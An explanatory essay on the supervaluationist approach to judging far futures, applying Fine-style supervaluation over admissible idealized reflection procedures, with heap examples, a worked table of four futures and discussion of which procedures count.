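# Judging Far Futures by Agreement Among Idealized Values: The Supervaluationist Approach

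## Idealized values and futures whose inhabitants no longer share ours

Many philosophers judge whether a far future would be good by the values people would hold after ideal reflection, with better information, more argument and fewer inconsistencies, rather than by the values people hold now. This standard can give conflicting answers if different ways of reflecting would lead the same person to different values. One response is the supervaluationist approach, which counts a future as determinately good if every legitimate way of reflecting would lead the person to judge it good, determinately bad if every one would lead them to judge it bad, and indeterminate otherwise.

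### A future of lineages

Suppose that, many thousands of years from now, our descendants occupy a few hundred star systems. Some are biological, some are uploads (human minds that run as software), and some descend from artificial minds that people built. Over the generations, lineages that spent their resources on growth outgrew the others. Their conscious, overriding goal is now to have more descendants. They are superb engineers, but they take no holidays, make music only when it helps them recruit partners, and look after the weak only when doing so benefits a lineage. They know from their archives what people in our century cared about, and it puzzles them.

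The case adapts a prediction by the economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*. Evolution has always favoured creatures that act as if they wanted many descendants, but humans do this through a complicated mix of habits and desires that they understand poorly. Hanson expects a simple, explicit goal to work better across varied and changing environments, so with enough further selection our descendants would come to hold that goal directly. Government would not obviously prevent this. If a world government rationed reproduction, selection would favour whoever was best at winning its approval. Hanson thinks the only way to prevent the change is to halt evolution under a strong civilization-wide government, and he does not think that would be worth it.

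We don't know how bleak such a world would be. In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes "locust-like" value systems, in which all that matters is growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. He worries that hard competition would gradually eliminate consciousness, pleasure, beauty and leisure because they are inefficient. But he also gives reasons for doubt. Beings with locust-like values would have to be intelligent to build spaceships, and any intelligent mind that reflects on itself may be conscious. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a 2026 talk, discusses the fear that AIs able to replicate very quickly would compete human values out of existence. A critic, replying to the LessWrong version of the talk, reads parts of it as suggesting that friendship, love and play might win such a competition, and disagrees, partly because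 an AI that acquires more chips can simply run more copies of itself. The problem of evaluation arises as long as a future like the one above is possible, even if we can't predict how bleak it would be.

Value drift is gradual change in what a population values over generations, whether or not anyone would endorse the change on reflection. The spread of the belief that slavery is wrong was value drift, for example. Influence over the future can also shift from some values to others without anyone changing their mind. *The future of values* points out that new institutions could change whether selfishness or altruism prevails within a person whose values stay the same.

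### Our standards or theirs

The lineage civilization looks dreadful by the values people hold today, but earlier generations could have said the same about us. Hanson's *On Disowning Descendants* says that foragers who lived beside farmers often despised the farmers' way of life, and that farmers in turn despised industrial life. Hanson compares people who recoil from their likely descendants to parents about to disown a child. A parent whose child refuses to fight in a war should first ask whether patriotism is a core value or an opinion the parent picked up in support of something deeper. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds a reason to distrust the feeling that history has been heading towards the right values. Modern people are products of the process that led to modern values, so they naturally see that process as progress.

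All this shows only that present values might be mistaken. Hanson grants that someone who has studied the descendants closely and still wants to disown them may be right to do so.

The opposite policy is to let the inhabitants judge, so that a civilization is good if they approve of it. This standard is far too easy to meet. The Alignment Forum's entry on *normative extrapolated volition* considers a pill that makes whoever takes it want to kill people. It argues that the pill doesn't change whether killing is right; the person who took it now wants to do something other than what is right. Breeding and design could change values in a similar way, but more slowly. Forethought imagines digital minds designed never to complain, and even to enjoy their servitude, and suggests that the servitude might still be bad. If contentment were enough, any process that produced contented inhabitants would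 thereby produce a good civilization, and whatever values won out through competition would always count as good.

(The descendants' own values may still bear heavily on what is good *for them*. A person who wants a large lineage and gets one has gained something. Whether it is good that the future consists of such people is a further question.)

### Values after reflection

A better standard would allow that we could be wrong without letting whoever comes later decide. The best-known candidate is what Carlsmith calls *idealizing subjectivism*. On this view, something has intrinsic value relative to an agent if and only if, and because, the agent would have certain evaluative attitudes (such as desires, commitments, judgments and plans) towards it after some procedure of idealization. Someone who believes that values exist independently of anybody's attitudes can agree that ideal reflection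 would discover what is valuable, but would reject the "because". The idealizing subjectivist holds that the attitudes reached through reflection are what make the thing valuable.

Two of Carlsmith's cases show what idealization is supposed to correct. Alfred wants his puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but doesn't know that Doggo is a simple robot without consciousness. If he knew, he would stop caring about Doggo in that way. Harriet has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she did not have it. In both cases, the subjectivist wants to say that the present attitude is, or at least could be, mistaken by the person's own standards.

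One fact about Doggo is enough to correct Alfred, but no fact about the co-worker does the same for Harriet, who has both a cruel desire and a wish to be rid of it. An idealization that removes the cruel desire favors the wish, and so far nothing explains why the wish should take priority.

A *reflection procedure* is a specified way of improving a person's or group's attitudes that ends in a set of values. The person or group is the *judge*, the initial attitudes are the *starting attitudes*, and the resulting values are the *idealized values*. For the lineage civilization, the judge is us, or one of us, and the question is what we would think of that civilization after reflecting well.

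The idea is much older than its present name. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, surveys "ideal-advisor" accounts, four of which are classics. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows every non-moral fact, has unlimited powers of imagination, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want the actual person to want. For Michael Smith, a claim about what people have reason to do is true only if the desires of fully rational agents would converge on it. Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly confronts it with relevant information, as vividly as possible. Philosophers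 still argue over the details. For example, Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that Railton's account can do everything it is meant to do.

### Why reflection may not have one answer

Brandt suggested that an act is wrong if it would be prohibited by any moral code that all fully rational people would tend to support, but allowed that this definition would need changing if rational people turned out not to support the same code. The same difficulty can arise with just one person.

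A person's idealized values may depend on the order in which they learn things. Carlsmith gives an example: you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, so you move to Delaware with her and read Seneca, and your values develop differently than they would have if you had met somebody else. Such accidents may still matter even though the idealized person eventually reads every book, because reading one book changes how a person reads the next, and two orders of reading may lead to different values. The problem is harder with experience, because perhaps a person can judge some lives only by living them, and living one may leave the person unable to judge another without bias.

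Internal conflict is the other source of divergence, and full information does little to resolve it. If the facts don't determine which of Harriet's two desires should win, learning more of them won't help her choose. The same goes for less dramatic conflicts. Forethought lists several settings that any procedure has to fix: how much weight to give first intuitions against the simplicity of a theory, which arguments count as persuasive, how far the process may move from the starting attitudes, and whether consistency deserves priority. A judge could in principle choose all of these, but the choice might itself depend on something as trivial as the weather or what the judge ate for breakfast.

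Carlsmith contrasts humans with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers have put "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its design. Engineers could make Clippy smarter and better informed, and check at each step that the slot still held the same words. Humans have no slot that holds their values. Their beliefs, desires and habits form a jumble that the idealization procedure is meant to turn into something definite, so nobody can test the procedure by asking whether it kept the person's real values intact.

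Carlsmith illustrates this with a thought experiment about "galaxy Joe." A human brain can't hold full information, so a fully informed Joe Carlsmith would have to be something like a being with a brain the size of a galaxy. Suppose this being shows ordinary Joe its ideal world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines and compute something for which humans have no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Ordinary Joe could instead create a world of puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe sincerely warns him that this would be a ridiculous mistake. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that ordinary Joe cannot. Or the long process of enhancement may have gone wrong and produced an alien that began as Joe. By hypothesis,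 Joe would agree with galaxy Joe after going through the process, but the same was true of the pill.

There may also be many galaxy Joes, all fully informed, who got there by different routes and want different worlds.

Disagreements of this kind matter most for the far future. In ordinary life, people with different ultimate values agree about a lot, because health and wealth serve almost any goal. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. People who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in different directions are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. Powerful technology increases the divergence by letting people pursue exactly what they value. Carlsmith makes a similar point in the 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, using classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible on balance, and negative utilitarians, who want as little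 suffering as possible. The two groups have similar temperaments and even share blogs, but given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

### Three responses

One response is to hope for convergence, meaning that every sensible procedure eventually leads a given judge to nearly the same values, whatever the order of reading. Some disagreement would surely disappear, because much of it rests on factual mistakes. There is little evidence about the rest, and Carlsmith calls strong convergence among humans a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Forethought argues against expecting it if there are no objective moral facts. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is and which experiences contain the most of it. That argument concerns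 different people. One person's possible selves at least share a starting point, so convergence is more likely among them, though still only a hope.

Another response is for the judge to choose one procedure, most obviously the one they currently trust most, and abide by it. But the judge may be as torn about procedures as about everything else. The choice also places their trust in that procedure beyond criticism, yet a judge who learned that the procedure would wipe out something they cherished might reasonably blame the procedure. Carlsmith ultimately accepts a good deal of choice here, and treats possible idealized selves as advisers with only the authority the actual person decides to give them. On that view, some questions about distant futures call for a decision because no amount of further inquiry would answer them.

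The remaining response, the supervaluationist approach, is to count only what all the legitimate procedures agree on. They probably agree on some things. Carlsmith notes that none of a normal person's remotely plausible idealized selves would want to spend everything on eating bricks or torturing cats. The approach takes its name and logic from the theory of vague language, in which a sentence is true overall if it is true on every admissible interpretation, as List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) explain in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*.

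The approach seems to have no single founding text. Its parts come from metaethics, the theory of vagueness and writing on the long-term future. List and colleagues apply supervaluationist logic to morality, noting that practically all moral theories condemn torturing babies but disagree about trolley problems, in which saving several people means sacrificing another. Piggins and Salles (2007), in *Instances of Indeterminacy*, survey its use in cases where comparisons break down. Metaethics offers less material than one would expect. Adler remarks that metaethicists have given no sustained attention to how the preferences of ideal advisors combine when the advisors disagree. Firth's formula, which refers to "any ideal observer", comes close to a rule of unanimity. But under that formula an act is not right if ideal observers disagree about it, whereas a supervaluationist would say that it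 is indeterminate whether the act is right.

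## Supervaluation and how it applies to futures

Supervaluation is a method for handling sentences that seem to be neither true nor false. Piggins and Salles trace it to Mehlberg, who described it in 1958 as a theory of vague terms. Van Fraassen (1966), in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, named the method and applied it to names that refer to nothing. Since there is no Pegasus, "Pegasus is white" seems to be neither true nor false. But "Pegasus is white or Pegasus is not white" seems true, because it is true whichever truth value we give to "Pegasus is white". Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, worked out the method for vague words in detail, and the supervaluationist approach to futures borrows this version.

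### Heaps

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. A million grains of sand piled together make a heap and one grain does not, but a competent speaker would hesitate to classify some piles in between, even after counting every grain. Fine regards vagueness as a deficiency of meaning and illustrates it with an invented word. A number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, and there is no other rule. The definition doesn't determine whether 14 is nice, so no mathematical discovery could answer the question.

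A *precisification* of a vague word makes it fully precise while respecting its clear cases. For "heap", a precisification can be just a cutoff: a pile is a heap if it has at least *k* grains. Suppose that piles of fewer than 10 grains are clearly not heaps and that piles of 100 or more clearly are. Then only cutoffs from 10 to 100 are *admissible*. A cutoff of 5 would count six grains as a heap, and a cutoff of 1,000 would exclude piles that are clearly heaps. Roberts adds in *Supervaluationism Without Gaps* that an admissible precisification cannot include one thing and exclude another that clearly fits the word better. A rule that counted 50 grains as a heap but not 60 would therefore be inadmissible, even though it would respect all the clear cases.

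A statement is *supertrue* if it is true on every admissible precisification and *superfalse* if it is false on every one. "A pile of 500 grains is a heap" is supertrue. "A pile of 50 grains is a heap" is true on the cutoffs from 10 to 50 and false on those from 51 to 100, so it is neither.

The statement "this pile of 50 grains is a heap or it is not" is supertrue, although neither half is. The first half is true if a heap needs at least 30 grains, and the second is true if it needs at least 80, but every cutoff makes one half or the other true.

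The same thing happens with the claim that some single grain makes the difference. The sorites paradox, traditionally credited to the ancient Greek logician Eubulides, starts from the premises that a large pile is a heap and that removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. Applied repeatedly, they imply that a single grain is a heap. But on any admissible cutoff *k*, a pile of *k* grains is a heap and a pile of *k* − 1 is not, so the premise about removing one grain is superfalse, and "there is a number *n* such that *n* grains make a heap and *n* − 1 do not" is supertrue. But no particular number works on every cutoff. "Fifty grains make a heap and forty-nine do not" is true on exactly one of the 91 admissible cutoffs.

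To express the difference, supervaluationists add an operator, "determinately" (Fine's word is "definitely"). "Determinately S" is true if S is true on every admissible precisification, and false otherwise. Write D for the operator, H(*n*) for "*n* grains make a heap", ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ∃*n* for "for some number *n*". Then:

- D(H(50) ∨ ¬H(50)) is true, but D H(50) ∨ D ¬H(50) is false.
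- D ∃*n* (H(*n*) ∧ ¬H(*n* − 1)) is true, but ∃*n* D(H(*n*) ∧ ¬H(*n* − 1)) is false.

In each line, the two formulas differ only in where D stands. (If it is unclear which cutoffs are admissible, one may need to write D more than once.)

Borderline statements can also constrain each other. Nothing settles whether 50 grains make a heap, or whether 60 do, but on every cutoff, if 50 do then 60 do. Fine calls such links *penumbral connections*, and they are his main argument against theories that simply add "indefinite" as a third truth value. He imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other. "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite. Each sentence joins two indefinite statements with "and", so no rule that calculates the value of a conjunction from the values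 of its parts can be right about both. Supervaluation gives the right result for both because it evaluates each conjunction on whole precisifications, and the blob is pink and small on some of them but pink and red on none.

Fine also argues that supertruth is the only account that meets four conditions. A fully precise language should obey classical logic. It should be possible to extend any partial sharpening of a language to full precision. A statement that already has a truth value should keep it as the language becomes more precise, a condition Fine calls stability. And it should be possible to resolve an indefinite statement as either true or false.

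### True statements with no true part

Some critics do not accept that an "or" statement can be true when neither half is true. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, quotes Jamie Tappenden's caricature of such a critic, who responds to the claim that "either φ or ψ" is true by stamping a foot, banging the table and repeating the words in capital letters. Iacona, in *Vagueness and Relative Truth*, describes the intuition behind the objection. A disjunction seems to be true because one of its disjuncts is true, and a claim that something exists seems to be true because some instance of it is true.

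Fine replies that the critic confuses two senses of "true". One is truth on a single precisification, where there are no truth-value gaps and a disjunction is true only if one of its halves is. The other is truth on all precisifications, which allows gaps and lets a disjunction be true when neither half is. Fine offers ambiguity as a parallel. If John has gone to a river bank but not to a money bank, "John went to the bank or he did not" is true on both meanings of "bank", though each half is false on one of them.

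The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* relates Michael Tye's objection to this parallel between vagueness and ambiguity. Tye objects that logicians normally disambiguate a sentence before they apply logic to it. If an ambiguous sentence is true on every reading, it follows only that it would have been true had somebody picked one. Fine's view offers a response, because he thinks speakers grasp the two phenomena differently. He likens an ambiguous sentence to several pictures laid on top of each other, and a vague sentence to one unfinished picture with notes in the margin about how to complete it. An unfinished picture can fairly count as realistic if every completion that follows the notes is realistic. Fine points out that anyone who gives up "it is a heap or it is not" must also give up at least one of three other things, namely the principle that nothing both is and is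 not a heap, de Morgan's laws relating "and" to "or", or the freedom to replace "not not-A" with "A".

The supertrue claim that some grain makes the difference is harder to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry about "ontological honesty", with childhood as the example. The supervaluationist asserts that there is a number of days after which a human being stops being a child but, when pressed, adds that of course there isn't really a sharp threshold.

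The operator D removes at least the appearance of bad faith, because it lets the supervaluationist say that there is a threshold but that no number is determinately the threshold. People who laugh at the idea of a last day of childhood presumably have the second claim in mind. Fine also explains why the sorites premise is tempting. The number that refutes it changes from one precisification to the next, so nobody can produce a counterexample. The account will still not satisfy anyone who takes "there is" to mean that an instance can be produced, and that is a real drawback. Other theories have drawbacks too. Epistemicists, who hold that vagueness is a form of ignorance, must say that a last day of childhood exists and that nobody can know which day it is.

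Another objection is to the precisifications themselves. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated; and It Can't Be Supervalued*, argue that if sentences without truth values create a philosophical problem, supervaluation does not solve it. Varzi links their complaint to an older one by David Sanford, who asked how we could learn about a vague language by examining precise ones that nobody speaks. Having borderline cases is part of the meaning of "small", and a precise substitute would have none. Varzi recalls Fine's view that the ways in which a word could become precise are already part of its meaning. Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin answer instead that no single precisification has to reflect everything about a word. Having borderline cases is a feature of the whole set of precisifications, just as disagreement is a feature of a committee and not of any one member.

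### Truth, or only determinate truth?

In the usual version of the theory, which Roberts calls "gappy", truth is the same thing as supertruth. "Fifty grains make a heap" is then neither true nor false, which explains why nobody can find out whether it is true.

The gappy view has to give up *disquotation*, the principle that "S" is true if and only if S. Fifty grains either make a heap or do not. If disquotation held for both "fifty grains make a heap" and its negation, one of the two sentences would be true, and there would be no gap.

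Some ordinary patterns of inference also fail once the language contains "determinately". Whenever "fifty grains make a heap" is supertrue, so is "fifty grains determinately make a heap", and on the gappy view this makes the inference from the first to the second valid. The same holds for the negation. Proof by cases should then take us from "fifty grains make a heap or they do not" to "fifty grains determinately make a heap or determinately do not", but the premise is supertrue and the conclusion is false. Similar examples create problems for conditional proof, contraposition and *reductio ad absurdum*.

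Roberts prefers a "resolute" version, in which supertruth is sufficient but not necessary for truth. He treats "true" as vague in the same way as the statements it applies to. If the cutoff for a heap is 30 grains, then fifty grains make a heap, and the sentence "fifty grains make a heap" is true. Disquotation therefore holds on every cutoff, and so does the principle that every statement is either true or false. Varzi reaches a related position through logic. He defends "local" validity, on which an argument is valid if, on each precisification separately, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. This restores the classical rules and fits the way people reason about borderline cases. A speaker who cannot say whether one man is short can still reason that, if he is, his shorter brother is too.

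Timothy Williamson had already considered a view like Roberts's and thought it left supervaluationism with no statable content. If "fifty grains make a heap" is either true or false, and "determinately" is no longer connected to truth, then it is unclear what "not determinately" could mean except that nobody can know. *Saying More (or Less) Than One Thing* presents Williamson's conclusion as a choice among three options: classical logic fails, disquotation fails, or vagueness is ignorance. Roberts and Iacona both deny that these are the only options. In *Vagueness and Relative Truth*, Iacona keeps the precisifications but drops the second step, so that a vague sentence is true or false only relative to a precisification. He then has to explain why ordinary speakers feel entitled to call "a thousand grains make a heap" simply true.

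The dispute may matter less than the exchanges suggest. Fine recognizes two notions of truth. The first obeys disquotation and is exactly as vague as the sentence it is applied to. The second is the first with "definitely" in front of it. Fine reserves the ordinary word "true" for the second, whereas Roberts would use it for the first. Both can agree about which statements are determinately true, and the definitions for futures need only determinate truth.

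When the admissible procedures disagree about a future, a gappy supervaluationist will say that it is neither true nor false that the future is good. A resolute one will say that it is good or it is not, though neither determinately. The resolute description is hard to reconcile with idealizing subjectivism. If a judge's attitudes after reflection are what make something valuable, and legitimate reflection could lead the judge to either of two opposite attitudes, it is hard to see what would make one of them correct. Somebody who believes in values independent of all attitudes can say that the future is good or is not, but for that person the disagreement among procedures is only conflicting evidence about a hidden fact. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, makes a corresponding distinction for action, between cases where there is something an agent ought to do but the agent cannot find out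 what, and cases where it is indeterminate what the agent ought to do.

### From cutoffs to procedures

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith compares the indeterminacy of idealized values to that of baldness. Some people really are bald, even though nothing settles exactly who counts as bald.

There is also a precedent for applying the method to evaluations. Piggins and Salles discuss the economist and philosopher John Broome, who treats "better than" and "more impressive than" as vague. St Peter's in Rome is more impressive than Stonehenge, and Stonehenge is more impressive than a small village chapel, but Broome thinks there is no determinate answer to whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge. Amartya Sen came close to the same method in his work on inequality. Economists' measures of inequality can rank two income distributions differently, and Sen proposed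 calling one distribution more unequal than another only if all the relevant measures agree. When judging the value of futures, reflection procedures take the place of these measures.

Fix a judge, with that judge's starting attitudes. Let P be the set of reflection procedures that are admissible for this judge. Each procedure *p* in P ends in a set of idealized values, and a function *v*ₚ represents those values by giving a number to every fully described future. Set *v*ₚ at zero for the empty future, in which nobody exists for things to go well or badly for. Then, for any futures *x* and *y*:

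- *x* is **determinately good** if *v*ₚ(*x*) > 0 for every *p* in P.
- *x* is **determinately bad** if *v*ₚ(*x*) < 0 for every *p* in P.
- It is **indeterminate** whether *x* is good if *v*ₚ(*x*) > 0 for some *p* in P but not for all, and indeterminate whether *x* is bad if *v*ₚ(*x*) < 0 for some but not for all.
- *x* is **determinately better** than *y* if *v*ₚ(*x*) > *v*ₚ(*y*) for every *p* in P.

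A future that scores zero under every procedure is determinately neither good nor bad, so it does not count as indeterminate. P must also contain at least one procedure. If P were empty, any claim about every *p* in P would be vacuously true, so every future would be both determinately good and determinately bad.

The futures have to be fully described so that disagreement about values does not get mixed up with ignorance of facts. "A galaxy full of uploads" is too thin a description. Two procedures might assign it different values only because one treats the uploads as conscious and the other does not. A full description specifies whether they are conscious and what their lives are like, so any remaining disagreement is about how much these things matter.

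The four definitions depend only on whether each value is above or below zero and on how each procedure ranks the futures, so doubling every value under one procedure would not change how they apply. The set-up gives different procedures no common unit, so a score of 8 under one does not indicate more approval than a score of 5 under another.

A numerical function also assumes that each procedure leaves the judge able to compare any two futures, but real reflection might well leave gaps. Piggins and Salles allow for such gaps in "better than" by letting a sharpening be an incomplete ranking. They also explain the choice between two ways of treating disagreement, which the definitions for futures leave implicit. When Sen's measures disagree, his rule makes it false that one distribution is more unequal than the other, which Broome would call hard indeterminacy. Under a supervaluationist rule,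 the claim is neither true nor false, which Broome calls soft indeterminacy. The definitions for futures follow the soft reading, so if admissible procedures disagree about whether *x* is better than *y*, the judge should not conclude that *x* is not better.

### Four futures

Suppose that a judge has four admissible procedures. The one labelled p1 leads the judge to prize complexity and achievement, whether or not anyone experiences them. With p2, the judge ends up caring mostly about the quality of conscious experience, and regards an elaborate world without any as slightly worse than nothing. With p3 the judge comes to value change and discovery and finds stagnation mildly bad, and with p4 comfort and security matter most. The judge considers these futures:

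- **A**: flourishing, conscious descendants whose arts would strike us as very strange.
- **B**: miserable labour in the service of growth, a grimmer version of the lineage civilization.
- **C**: an intricate culture in which nobody is conscious.
- **D**: a comfortable world that never changes.

The scores are invented, and the empty future is at zero throughout.

| Future | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Verdict |
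|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 | determinately good |
| B | −9 | −4 | −7 | −8 | determinately bad |
| C | 9 | −1 | 2 | −2 | indeterminate |
| D | 2 | 4 | −1 | 5 | indeterminate |

A is determinately good because all its scores are positive, even though the scores and the reasons for them vary a good deal across procedures. B is determinately bad because all its scores are negative. The unconscious culture, C, is indeterminate because it is good under p1 and p3 but bad under p2 and p4. The static world, D, is good under every procedure except p3, but one exception is enough to make it indeterminate.

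A is not determinately better than D, even though A is determinately good and D is not. A scores higher than D under p1, p2 and p3, but under p4 D scores 5 and A only 3. A determinately good future scores higher than the empty future under every procedure, but under one procedure it can still score lower than a future that falls below the empty one under another. Nor is A determinately better than C, because C scores one point higher under p1. Neither C nor D is determinately better than the other, since C scores higher under p1 and p3 and D scores higher under the rest. The only determinate comparisons in the table involve B, which is determinately worse than each of the others.

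Supervaluation gives odd results for futures, as it does for heaps. C is the best of the four futures under p1, A under p2 and p3, and D under p4. So it is supertrue that one of A, C and D is the best, although none of them is determinately the best.

"C is good or D is good" is also supertrue, though less obviously. C and D are each indeterminate, but at least one of them is good under every procedure: both under p1, D under p2, C under p3, and D under p4. This penumbral connection arises because p3, the only procedure under which the static world (D) is bad, leads to values that favour an intricate culture even without consciousness. A judge who learns that at least one of the two futures is good will naturally ask which, as Tappenden's foot-stamping critic would. The approach has no answer, because which future is good depends on the procedure.

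Other connections between judgments hold no matter how the procedures disagree. Let D+ be like D, but with a small addition that raises its score by half a point under every procedure, so that D+ is determinately better than D. It is still indeterminate whether either is good, since under p3 D scores −1 and D+ scores −0.5. But "if D is good, then D+ is good" is supertrue, just as it is supertrue that if 50 grains make a heap, 60 do.

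Proof by cases is also easy to misuse here. It is supertrue that C is either good or not good, but a judge cannot infer from this that either the values reached through p1 and p3 or those reached through p2 and p4 must be the right ones about C. That conclusion would give one side an authority that the admissible procedures do not determinately give to either.

### Moving the zero

Whether a future is "determinately good" or "determinately bad" depends on which future is assigned zero value. The empty future is a natural zero if the question is whether a civilization would be better than none. If the question is whether a future would improve on the world as it is, the zero would be a continuation of that world, and the verdicts might differ.

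If the present resembles D and the judge sets the zero there, A's scores under the four procedures become 6, 1, 7 and −2, so A is no longer determinately good. If the zero is at B instead, A scores 17, 9, 13 and 11, C scores 18, 3, 9 and 6, and D scores 11, 8, 6 and 13. All three are then determinately good, but only in the sense that they are better than misery.

Moving the zero doesn't affect whether one future is determinately better than another. Under any given procedure, it shifts the values of both futures by the same amount, so their order stays the same. But "determinately good" in effect means "determinately better than whichever future is set at zero", so calling a future determinately good needs the qualification "compared with an empty future".

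Using an empty future as the zero point also gives some procedures unusual influence. Suppose one admissible procedure would turn the judge into a negative utilitarian, for whom only suffering counts. No future contains less suffering than an empty one, so under this procedure no future scores above zero. With that procedure in P, no future could be determinately good, however highly all the others rated it, though many could still be determinately bad.

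### Sharpening a word and correcting a judge

Under every admissible cutoff for "heap," one grain is not a heap and a million grains are, as ordinary speakers would say. Fine's theory requires this. Sharpening a word extends its meaning without changing it, and under his stability condition a statement that is already true stays true through all further sharpening. Reflection, however, is supposed to correct the judge, even on matters about which the judge felt no doubt.

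Alfred, from the previous section, cares wholeheartedly about his robot puppy, so he is not a borderline case. On one description, he always cared about conscious animals, and learning the truth corrects a factual mistake without changing his values. Carlsmith has other examples that are harder to redescribe this way. Cindy, for instance, thinks of herself as an average utilitarian, someone who wants the average level of well-being to be as high as possible. If she knew more about the view's counterintuitive implications, she would try to increase the total instead, which is a change in her ultimate aim.

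Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it is permissible to buy such a suit when the money could have saved a distant child, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. All three judgements may seem perfectly clear to him, but they cannot all be right, so any procedure that ends in consistent values must overturn at least one of them. If an admissible procedure had to preserve every clear case, as an admissible cutoff does, Giovanni would have no admissible procedures. It remains an open question whether there are some clear cases that a procedure must preserve.

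"A million grains make a heap" is supertrue by construction, because any cutoff that makes it false is inadmissible for that reason. No such rule guarantees that B is determinately bad. Its row is negative because all four reflection procedures happen to end in values that condemn miserable labour, and one of them might have ended elsewhere. A judge can therefore learn something from their agreement that consulting present feelings would not show, but cannot be sure in advance that the procedures will agree, even about the cases that now seem most obvious.

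It also revives Fodor and Lepore's objection in a new form: why should the values of selves the judge has never been bear on what is valuable relative to the judge now? A reply modeled on Fine's would be that the ways people would change their minds are already part of what they value. The corresponding claim about words is plausible, since anyone who has learned "heap" has some grasp of how far the word could stretch. Carlsmith has doubts about the claim for people. Idealizers hope that a person's present attitudes already settle which values they would reach on reflection, or at least which group of similar values, but he suspects that for many people this is not yet settled. Clear cases limit how far a precisification of "heap" can go, but if he is right, a judge's present convictions do not by themselves limit how far reflection may go.

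## Which reflection procedures count as admissible

A verdict is determinate only if every admissible procedure agrees, so verdicts depend heavily on which procedures belong to the set P. Some procedures obviously don't belong. A knock on the head or careful rewiring of the brain could make almost anyone value bricks or suffering, and if such treatments counted as reflection, hardly any future would be determinately good or bad. But an idealizing subjectivist can't exclude them for leading to the wrong values, because on that view the right values just are the ones that legitimate reflection produces. Benado similarly argues that ideal observer theories would be circular if they defined the ideal conditions as those in which people get the right results.

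### A novel and a machine

In one of Carlsmith's cases, an altruist learns that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and that it would convert them too. The novel contains no falsehoods or mistakes in logic. The altruist is inclined to call it brainwashing, but after reading it would say that it had shown them a more compelling way to live. The altruist can predict this change of mind perfectly, but that doesn't settle whether the later opinion deserves any authority.

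Carlsmith also describes a case from Carl Shulman, in which a machine produces bliss. People who spend time in it often come to see that time as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. These signals are the same in kind as those from travel, fine food or romantic love. Someone who now cares more about other things than about pleasure learns that the machine would change their mind too. The machine may create an addiction that the addict endorses, or it may reveal how good the experience really is, relative to that person.

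Suppose that in some future nearly everyone lives in bliss machines and does little else. A judge who had spent a year in one would presumably rate this future very highly, while a judge who had only read about them might think it a waste of a galaxy's resources. If P contains even one procedure that includes a stay in the machine and leads to such a high rating, the future cannot be determinately bad.

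### What information can do

A subjectivist needs a reason to require full information of a reflection procedure, even if it looks like the most neutral requirement. In the 2005 article *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch compares the judge to a watch. Putting a new battery in a watch makes sense because there is a fact about the time, which the watch should track. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and a new battery would improve nothing. Similarly, if a person's attitudes make things valuable, it is unclear why better-informed attitudes should count for more than their actual ones. Enoch suspects that subjectivists start from actual attitudes, notice that these give implausible results, and add conditions until the results improve.

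Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies with an ice cream example. To find out which flavour somebody likes best, a careful tester would cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure they were equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case toothpaste spoiled the first taste. The test can even be double-blind, so that nobody steers it towards a favourite. These precautions give the taster an accurate sense of what each flavour is like without presupposing a right answer. Sobel thinks informed desires have authority for the same reason. A desire that depends on a false picture of its object is, in a sense, not a desire for that object as it really is. Enoch continued the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

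The reply gives a reason to exclude the knock on the head, which does not give anyone a more accurate picture of the world, but no reason to exclude the novel or the machine. A fully informed judge would know what is in the novel, and may well need to spend time in the machine to know accurately what it is like.

The ice cream example is also a favourable case, as a referee for Sobel's article suggested. The taster already wanted an enjoyable flavour, and the information only helps them to find it. People who evaluate far futures often have no such settled aim. Of Carlsmith's eight examples of apparent error, only Alfred's mistake about his robot puppy straightforwardly resembles the ice cream example. Betty, for instance, is passionate about a cause but would reject that passion if she knew that it came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice. This fact matters only because Betty would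 rather not have passions with that kind of origin, and it does not show that the cause is any less worthwhile.

### Can anyone be fully informed?

Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could have an accurate sense of all their possible first kisses, because after several, a person can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anybody. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, lays out the argument's structure. Suppose a judge must live each possible life to assess it. If the judge lives them one after another, earlier lives affect how the judge experiences later ones. If the judge forgets each life before starting the next, the verdicts from different periods may conflict, and there is no obvious rule for combining them.

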